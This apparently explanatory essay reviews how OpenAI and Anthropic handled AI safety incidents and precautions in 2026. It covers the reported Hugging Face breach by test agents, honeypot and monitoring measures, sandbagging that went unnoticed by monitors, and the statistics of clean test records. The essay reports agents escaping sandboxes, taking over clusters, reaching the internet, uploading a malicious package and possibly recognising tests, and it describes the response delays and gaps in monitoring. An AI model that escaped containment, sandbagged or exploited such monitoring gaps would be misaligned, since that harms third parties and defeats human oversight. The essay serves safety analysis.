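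A hazard analysis of the test could have found much of this without predicting the exact flaws that the agents used. The ExploitGym paper had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. The agents had built the first message board using access that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. An analyst who asked what the supposedly isolated agents all shared would have found the same service, and could then have asked what would happen if an agent took control of it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the danger came from how the sandbox, service, tasks and model interacted.

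The Atlas F explosions showed that testing has hazards of its own, and system safety engineers have long treated it that way. OpenAI's framework covered this phase less fully. It required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only once a model reached the Critical threshold. A company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached that threshold, so the first dangerous test could happen before the requirement applied.

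Anthropic and Meta had related accidents. Anthropic's was the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which also happened during a cybersecurity test. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news article on the American congressman's website, attributes the incident to a configuration error by an independent company Meta had hired to test the model.

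Meta's case adds a hazard that OpenAI's lacks, because outside testing puts another organisation in charge of containing the model, even though it usually guards against a developer's bias. A stronger sandbox at Meta might not have helped if the testing company was running its own. Problems at the interfaces between organisations had also gone unnoticed on the Atlas and Titan projects.

### What OpenAI repaired

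Fly-fix-fly works only while failures are small enough to learn from. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but added that it "might be the last one we get".

OpenAI's strongest fix was to remove the compromised service from the research environment, which eliminated that path. Its other fixes were mainly barriers. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer, and behind two independent layers of network controls, so one flaw should no longer be enough for an escape. OpenAI also began to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

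OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI says this monitoring takes, on average, about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a lot of computing power for a precaution that produces nothing when all goes well, which helps to explain why developers might be tempted to monitor selectively.

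The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. About an hour could therefore pass before anyone stopped a dangerous agent. At Hugging Face, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one compromised server to control over several clusters. Stopping them within an hour would have made a great difference, though a faster attack might leave less time to respond.

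The new rule also makes staff justify continuing after an alert. In June, they looked at the evidence and saw no need to stop, but now they need positive evidence that the alert is false before they can continue. This improvement requires almost no computing power, and OpenAI could have adopted it before the breach.

### A test built from the breach

OpenAI also turned the breach into a test. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placed tempting targets, known as honeypots, in a simulated version of the environment, and observed whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, pursued the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, its more capable successor, never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

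This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation. It is also useful as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. But it is weak evidence about other kinds of failure, because OpenAI chose the situation after learning how its models had failed there, and had also been working to correct the same behaviour in training. The improvement may be limited to that behaviour.

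Even in the tested situation, a model can score zero and still sometimes misbehave. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs.

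Even low rates of misbehaviour matter because developers run so many agents. At a rate of one in 1,000, about ten out of 10,000 agents would misbehave, and Wijk and colleagues report that the July experiments launched tens of thousands. Agents that can communicate can also influence one another. One agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. OpenAI's description of the honeypot test does not mention this kind of influence.

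A model might also behave well because it recognises the honeypots. During the breach, agents reasoned at length about how the scorer worked, so a later model could plausibly consider whether a tempting target was part of a test. There is no evidence that Astra did so, but a zero score does not rule it out.

The behaviour of a related model is another reason for caution about Astra. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. But on 19 July, an internal model from the same family used material left over from the earlier break-in to regain control of the software service, then took over an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI stresses that this model had different later training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If so, OpenAI cannot assume that one version's good behaviour will carry over to another, and it needs to check each new version.

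### The next failure and the November safeguards

On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI published the honeypot results, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safeguards, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours.

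The barriers had failed again, but the new monitoring had worked. OpenAI responded much faster than in the summer, though if this was one of the most serious alerts, the response still took far longer than the 30-minute rule allows. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

By then OpenAI was also trying to find failures before its agents ran into them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving training into an offline environment and having the company's strongest models attack its boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. This part of the response most resembles hazard analysis, because OpenAI was deliberately looking for unknown weaknesses. This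 testing is less suited to finding human failures such as the decision on 27 June.

OpenAI published its updated safeguards on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the main lesson was that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Models in research now train offline, and OpenAI monitors all their output. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically, which removes the delay that mattered most in September.

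For other cases, OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment, and if Control Room itself fails, the research models stop too. However, it does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the command.

Isolation offers much less protection during internal deployment, when staff use a model for ordinary work and it can reach the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must therefore pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before staff can use it this way. Some of these tests replay records of past coding work. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This gives an employee who notices an odd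 message board another way to raise it, but the right to propose disclosure does not include authority to stop a run.

OpenAI has still not put all this into its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together, a plan that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described as a rewrite. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework for this was in progress. Such a rule would move the analysis earlier, from release to training.

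OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version seems to remain in force. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine announcements between 7 October and 9 November, none of them a new framework, and the November document describes current practice without replacing the old rules. OpenAI's practice is now stricter than the framework requires, but the company could relax it without changing the framework.

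## When have developers acted before any harm occurred?

Developers have acted before any harm occurred mainly when tests suggested that a new model might be dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, although some of its precautions that month were a response to the Hugging Face breach. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model. Opus 4 is the only one of these cases in which the company had written down in advance both what would trigger its safeguards and what those safeguards had to achieve.

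### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. No catastrophe had prompted the decision. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the protections, but applied them because it could not show that the model was far enough below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

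Under this "cannot rule out" standard, doubt counts against the model. Suppose a company worries about any model that would double a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. It runs a trial, which puts the true effect somewhere between 1.2 and 2.5 times. The trial has not shown that the model doubles the novice's chances, so a company that waited for proof could release it with ordinary protections. A company that has to rule the danger out must add stronger ones, because a doubling lies within the range. (The figures are invented.)

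The standard makes sense because an unnecessary safeguard uses some computing power and blocks some innocent questions, while a missing one could contribute to mass casualties. Its weakness is that someone must still decide how much evidence is enough. As models improve and pass the easier tests, staff can rule out fewer risks, as had happened with Anthropic's biology tests by February 2026.

Anthropic called its decision proactive and said its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it was not sure a model needed it. But the policy also required the higher standard for any model that staff had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. On that reading, Anthropic was doing what its policy required. This gives the company less credit but is better evidence for its framework, because a rule written beforehand led to a precaution that nobody had yet proved necessary.

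When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model didn't need ASL-3 but warned that models in the near future might. By the time Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had built classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It had trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. It also had slower checks of past conversations and offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the safeguards.

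Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and unusual traffic can trigger a block before the copy is complete. The company described this control as preliminary.

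These protections were meant to stop a user from getting extended help with a weapon through a jailbreak that works on almost any question, not to block every jailbreak or hide single facts available elsewhere. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, and planned to generate variations on each one and retrain the classifiers on them. That part of the plan is fly-fix-fly, although it applies to only one of several barriers. The rule was also slightly less fixed than it looked, because eight days before the release Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

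The protections required extra computing and staff time, and they led to refusals of some legitimate questions. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nobody can say whether the protections prevented an attack, for the reason Stieglitz gave in 1946.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, at least partly supported Anthropic's concern. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much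 better the model was at finding them in practice.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release. The caution delayed general sales of Anthropic's most capable kind of model by about two months.

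No rule required the restriction, since Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber operations. The case is therefore good evidence of judgement inside the company, but poor evidence that safety frameworks work. Without a threshold, Anthropic also had no published test for when the restriction could end, so outsiders could not compare the June safeguards with a standard set in April.

The restriction answers one of the safety engineers' objections to capability thresholds. McDermid and colleagues argued that nobody can assess a capability apart from the setting in which people use it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the setting by giving only defenders access to the model's abilities.

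But choosing customers to keep a hacking tool away from criminals does not control what the model does by itself. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) recalls that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

### Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are harder to classify because the company was repairing the damage from one failure while preparing for a model that might be more dangerous. The last column of this table is partly a matter of judgement.

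| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | The breach |
| Early August | Told a security conference that it was deliberately slowing research to improve security | Probably the breach |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | Capability tests |
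| Until 28 August | Held back large training runs for future versions of Astra | Both |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating | Capability tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limited cyber functions and extra monitoring | Both |

The announcement of 7 August is the clearest example of foresight. OpenAI acted the morning after concluding that Astra might be Critical, with only a few days of preliminary results and some expert assessments. It used the same "cannot rule out" reasoning as Anthropic did for Opus 4. It restricted the networks and tools available to Astra, strengthened the encryption of its weights and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would run the riskier tests. OpenAI told the government about the delay voluntarily, according to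 a White House official quoted by Axios.

In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing.

The breach still influenced the August measures, which added isolated test environments and monitoring during evaluations. The breach had shown that OpenAI lacked both in July. The capability tests gave OpenAI a reason to put Astra under tighter control. Without the breach, it might well have paused some work on Astra, but it would have known less about what to fix.

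### What the delay cost, and whether it came too late

Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, but the length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI held back only parts of the work and did not say when it would otherwise have released the model. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI also monitors every public use in which Astra can operate tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may have to review an action before the model continues, while a task that another company runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI's caution is more credible because it risked annoying paying customers.

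The most serious criticism of the pause is that it came late. OpenAI defined Critical in April 2025 and then had 16 months to write the safeguards for a model at that level, but it wrote them only after Astra had acquired the ability and agents in OpenAI's tests had attacked another company.

Those agents were also below the threshold, so they did not trigger the framework's strictest rules for development. The threshold was too high to prevent the only serious break-in that OpenAI's models are known to have carried out. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had adequate protections in July but did not use them in the operation where the breach occurred.

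OpenAI can fairly reply that Astra was not involved in the breach, and that the company slowed down before releasing Astra and before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. The pause came very soon after the test results, but it was late relative to the date of the rule.

OpenAI's monitors did not notice when Astra was instructed to perform badly on purpose in tests. This did not affect Astra's cybersecurity rating, which was already at the top of the scale. But it makes the "cannot rule out" standard more important and harder to apply, because a low score is weak grounds for ruling out a capability if the model can hide its ability.

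OpenAI has continued to delay models. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the safety requirements. The September pause in training, by contrast, came after an agent had escaped from its sandbox.

### Anthropic's pledges of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in an essay:

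- Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.
- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.
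- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training, not to a release as Johnson (2026) describes it in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause in releases is a separate measure with no fixed length. Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

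The training delay comes earlier in a model's life than any other case here. Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Astra all had their dangerous abilities, or possibly had them, before their developers acted, but this time the company can still change the design. According to InfoQ, staff are cleaning the pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, and Anthropic has begun to require a safety review of any important new algorithm before it is used in training. Cleaning the environments before training is much closer to designing a hazard out than what Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, when it mainly used its scan of the environments as evidence about a finished model.

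Anthropic is also making its weights harder to steal by moving its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and replacing software from other companies with its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

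Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The net delay is probably shorter, because Anthropic has not paused its smaller research projects, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Amodei expects those projects to recover some, "but far from all", of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day, which suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

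Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's statement that no specific security incident or concern prompted the delay. That may be true, but an accident had already helped change his mind about how fast AI should advance. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises the two developments behind that argument: AI systems were helping to build their successors across the industry, and Hugging Face had been breached. Anthropic was therefore learning partly from a competitor's failure, as aircraft makers do, and applying the lesson to a model it had not yet built.

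The waiting period is a much smaller step. It prevents the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. Anthropic exempts research aimed directly at safety and may lengthen the period later. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation of models would add little time. If Anthropic were six generations away from losing control, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. Häggström assumes that all other progress stops during each wait, so the real gain would be smaller. The number of generations is a guess, but even twelve would add less than six months.

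Anthropic needs time to study what a new model might do, but two weeks would not have been enough to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into someone else's systems. That discovery took the company about seven months.

### OpenAI's shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

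They suggest perplexity as a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. The logarithm of a model's perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the pieces of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next piece. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two would lower the perplexity to 2. InfoQ reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for later models.

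A number that every company calculates the same way would be harder to reinterpret than "dramatically faster progress". But perplexity mainly measures the results of pretraining, and a model's behaviour also depends on its later training, its tools and its surroundings. A research model trained for persistence, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, was behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A limit on perplexity might not have distinguished the two models.

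The proposal is also incomplete. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A limit that moves can still constrain developers if they settle the conditions for moving it beforehand, so Downes (2026) is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a start, but it has not defined a test of this that a model could fail.

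### What is binding

None of the November pledges binds either company. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time, and calls the waiting period an experiment. OpenAI has proposed an agreement that nobody has yet signed. California's SB 53 probably does not cover these promises, because they appear in essays and not in a safety framework. OpenAI's September plan to require safety documents before training continues has a similar status, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

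Both companies want rules that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI argues that cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept pace with their abilities, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others were careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports binding legislation and considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Until such laws exist, Anthropic could start training in January without breaking any rule, whatever its safety staff had achieved.

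### The cases and the five tests

| Test | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Astra | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone name the hazard first? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the search systematic? | In part, within a fixed list of weapons | In part, mainly for hacking ability | In part, but the breach exposed the gaps in containment | Unclear |
| Was there a limit set in advance? | Yes, though Anthropic narrowed the security standard | No | A trigger, but no standard for safeguards | No |
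| Did the analysis change the design or schedule? | Yes, the safeguards | Yes, the customers and the release date | Yes, the schedule and the safeguards | Yes, before training |
| Did the measures cover the whole class? | In part, they addressed only the most dangerous weapons | In part, they addressed misuse more than the model's own actions | Largely, for cyberattacks | Too early to judge |

OpenAI's shared limits are not in the table because no developer has done anything under them yet.

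All four cases pass the fourth test, which the flattering ChatGPT update and Grok's antisemitic posts failed. When developers expected a catastrophe on the scale of a weapon or a major cyberattack, they were willing to change or delay a product. The developers did worst on the second and third tests. In each case they started with a danger already on their list, and there is no published account of a wider search for hazards.

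The precautions have also become larger, while the rules behind them have become weaker. A written rule required Anthropic to add safeguards for Opus 4, and as far as outsiders know, Anthropic postponed nothing to do so. By November 2026 it was delaying an entire training run, though no rule required it to. In 2025, outsiders could compare Anthropic's conduct with its policy and object if the two did not match, but nobody can do this for the training delay or point to a rule that would have required Anthropic to delay its previous model as well.

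## Can learning from limited, monitored deployment be defended?

Developers can defend learning from limited, monitored deployment when people notice failures quickly, survive them and repair them before a more powerful model arrives, but not as the main protection against failures that stay hidden or do permanent damage. OpenAI, its critics and safety engineers all accept that people learn things from experience that they miss in analysis. They disagree about how many of frontier AI's dangers people can safely discover this way.

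### The developers' argument

OpenAI defends learning from limited, monitored deployment by pointing to the limits of testing. Testers can run only the cases they think of, and a test never quite matches real use. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI wrote in July 2026, after pausing its long-running model. Independent researchers Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) agree, pointing out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a developer could watch people use a system indefinitely and still not see every way it can fail.

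The next step in the argument is that real failures, even small ones, show how a model goes wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) provides some statistical support for this. Suppose testers try 520 prompts to find out whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts or only half as often. One harmful answer would provide about 266 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as none. Seeing none provides very little evidence because harmful answers are so rare at either rate that testers would expect that result.

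Limited access then keeps the damage small. If only a few monitored employees use a model, the company can pause it before a fault spreads. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, suggests further limits for riskier models, such as offering them only to trusted users, or keeping a model internal and releasing the tools the model has produced.

Finally, developers can learn from deployment before the stakes rise. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could practise only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to handle the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than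 opposes safety".

The argument depends mostly on this last step, which holds only if each model resembles the one before. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of using the post to rewrite its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be the opposite of the "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The post does not go that far, since it also says the best time to act is before a risk has fully developed, but it doesn't say how much doubt should be enough to stop a release.

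### A defence from outside the companies

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong that isn't tied to a product release, defends careful iteration. It imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that is mostly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. A very cautious team tries to make its corrigibility reliable. The team limits how many copies run and how fast, reads the system's reasoning, studies its internal workings and sets traps to catch bad behaviour.

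The essay sorts the obstacles into three groups and gives a guess at how likely each is to ruin the project: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception and 70 per cent for confusion about what the team is measuring. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30, or about 11 per cent.

An 11 per cent chance is not an endorsement, and the essay calls an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless. It claims only that nobody has shown that iteration must fail. Each test a system passes is some evidence about it, and many fields make progress despite problems that are hard to see. Experiments can also be useful when the final system has to work the first time. Engineers tested the parts of a warhead, for example, even though the warhead itself had to be safe the first time.

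A critic replying below the essay objects that training rewards a system for appearing to search its own mind for faults, which may be easier to fake than to do. The critic adds that people who use something visible to measure something hidden usually misunderstand the connection between them. The main dispute is whether behaviour under observation is good evidence of behaviour elsewhere. If it is, iteration can work even on deep problems, but if not, more testing will mostly make developers more confident without fixing those problems.

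### The safety engineers' reply

Safety engineers do not object to learning from failures. In a 2026 paper about hospitals, Leveson writes that designers learn from failure how to do better. But she considers such learning a supplement to prevention, because it works only when failures are visible, survivable and similar to later ones.

People often cross the limits of safe operation without an accident and conclude that what they did was safe, though the risk has not changed. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and gradual changes in how they worked combined to give a patient a massive overdose. Incentives can also hide failures. Leveson reports that when organisations rewarded groups for having the fewest incidents, employees reported fewer incidents and serious accidents increased.

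In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) applies the same concern to AI. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages. The programmers suppress the messages, and the errors continue unseen. Training a model on people's ratings can have a similar effect, because it rewards answers that look good, including those with faults the raters overlook. Wentworth accepts that this training also fixes some real problems, but the remaining ones can become harder to find.

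Whether people survive a failure depends on preparations they made before it. Leveson, drawing on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, writes that to recover, people need information showing that something is wrong, in time to prevent a loss, and some means of intervening. The operators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but they lost their instruments and much of their ability to act when a tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement.

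OpenAI's formula is similar, combining close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and the ability to pause. But monitors and pause mechanisms can fail too, so somebody has to analyse them before relying on them. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents carried out attacks for days without OpenAI noticing.

Similarity is the hardest of the three to judge. Leveson describes a nurse who had never given patients a certain drug before surgery, with no ill effects. The hospital then introduced a new operation that required the drug, but nobody told the nurse, and a patient was harmed. The nurse's long record of success came from other operations. Sometimes the next stage differs only in scale and duration. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but whose harm would have shown up only in a test lasting decades.

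### Repairing the symptom

A repair can also stop one failure without removing its cause. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* describes companies that play a sophisticated game of "whack-a-mole" because their investigators blame an operator or a broken part and ignore management decisions.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of OpenAI in July 2026. He praised the company for pausing its long-running model and describing the problems candidly, but argued that the repairs seemed mainly to catch the model's bad actions, not to remove its inclination to attempt them. One of the actions that OpenAI's new safeguards missed supports this. The model explored other machines running under its user's name and, for no good reason, tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

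OpenAI had found that the model forgot instructions during long tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that this was the main fault and thinks the model prioritised finishing the task over obeying its instructions. He argues that iteration is useful if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that those who only patch one issue after another are "sitting on a time bomb", since a smarter model will find routes that nobody has blocked. He also notes that models that escaped mostly did so to report a finished task. Developers might never learn of an escape that a model had a reason to hide.

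The criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI changed the model's training and found that it then behaved better over long tasks. But the criticism fits the repair before the Hugging Face breach very well, because staff closed the routes they knew about and agents found another within a day.

Dean Ball had already defended OpenAI's approach on the company's behalf when it published its account of the model. His team there studies where AI is going over the next six to twelve months, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball accepted that new risks can emerge as models work alone for longer, rejected both alarmism and complacency, and recommended "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". Mowshowitz replied that some alarm is warranted.

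Measurement could settle part of this disagreement. If a company counts the forbidden actions its model attempts, as well as those that succeed, it can tell whether a repair has made the model less inclined to attempt them or has only blocked them. OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but did not report how often the model attempted them before and after the repairs. The company has since moved towards Mowshowitz's position. In a later statement quoted by thezvi, it says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

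### How much a clean record proves

The limit on what OpenAI's honeypot test could prove about Astra follows from a general rule. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

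Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. The last column below assumes, for illustration, a product that people use 10 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
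|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 10 |

The bound is the worst rate that still fits the evidence, and the true rate may be much lower. But to claim a rate below one in a million on this evidence alone, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If each trial were a task lasting a full day, 10,000 agents working at once would need 300 days. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours this way would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore have to argue for safety mostly from the design.

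Limited deployment also restricts what a developer can observe. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a pilot with 1,000 uses has only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of revealing it. After a full release with 10 million uses a day, the same fault would occur about 1,000 times a day.

The number of trials also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents, notes that a clean record puts an upper limit on the overall risk only when combined with an estimate of how much harm failures would cause.

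Kaur shows that a clean test, one with no harmful responses, is still valuable for common harms. If a model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts, 299 prompts keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5 per cent. AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts, is large enough for that. But a clean test is weaker evidence about rare harms. Suppose a model has one of two harm rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even a clean test of 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

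Choosing the right test is much more efficient than adding prompts. In Kaur's invented example, an attack works nine times in ten on an unsafe model and one time in ten on a safe one. If that attack fails once, testers learn as much as they would from about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts when testing for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries. But they have to know which attack to try, and a hazard analysis is one way to find out.

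### When the model changes

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the 3/*n* rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. AI developers can rarely guarantee either condition.

The probability of failure changes whenever a developer retrains a model, gives it new tools or alters its instructions. Strictly, the count of clean trials should restart at zero after a repair. A developer with 1,000 clean trials on each of three versions cannot treat them as 3,000 trials of one model unless it can show that all three versions fail at the same rate. Users also change the probability when they find new tasks for an unchanged model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that its bounds may not hold when the situations testers prepare differ from those an agent reaches in real use, or when the agent improves from one attempt to the next.

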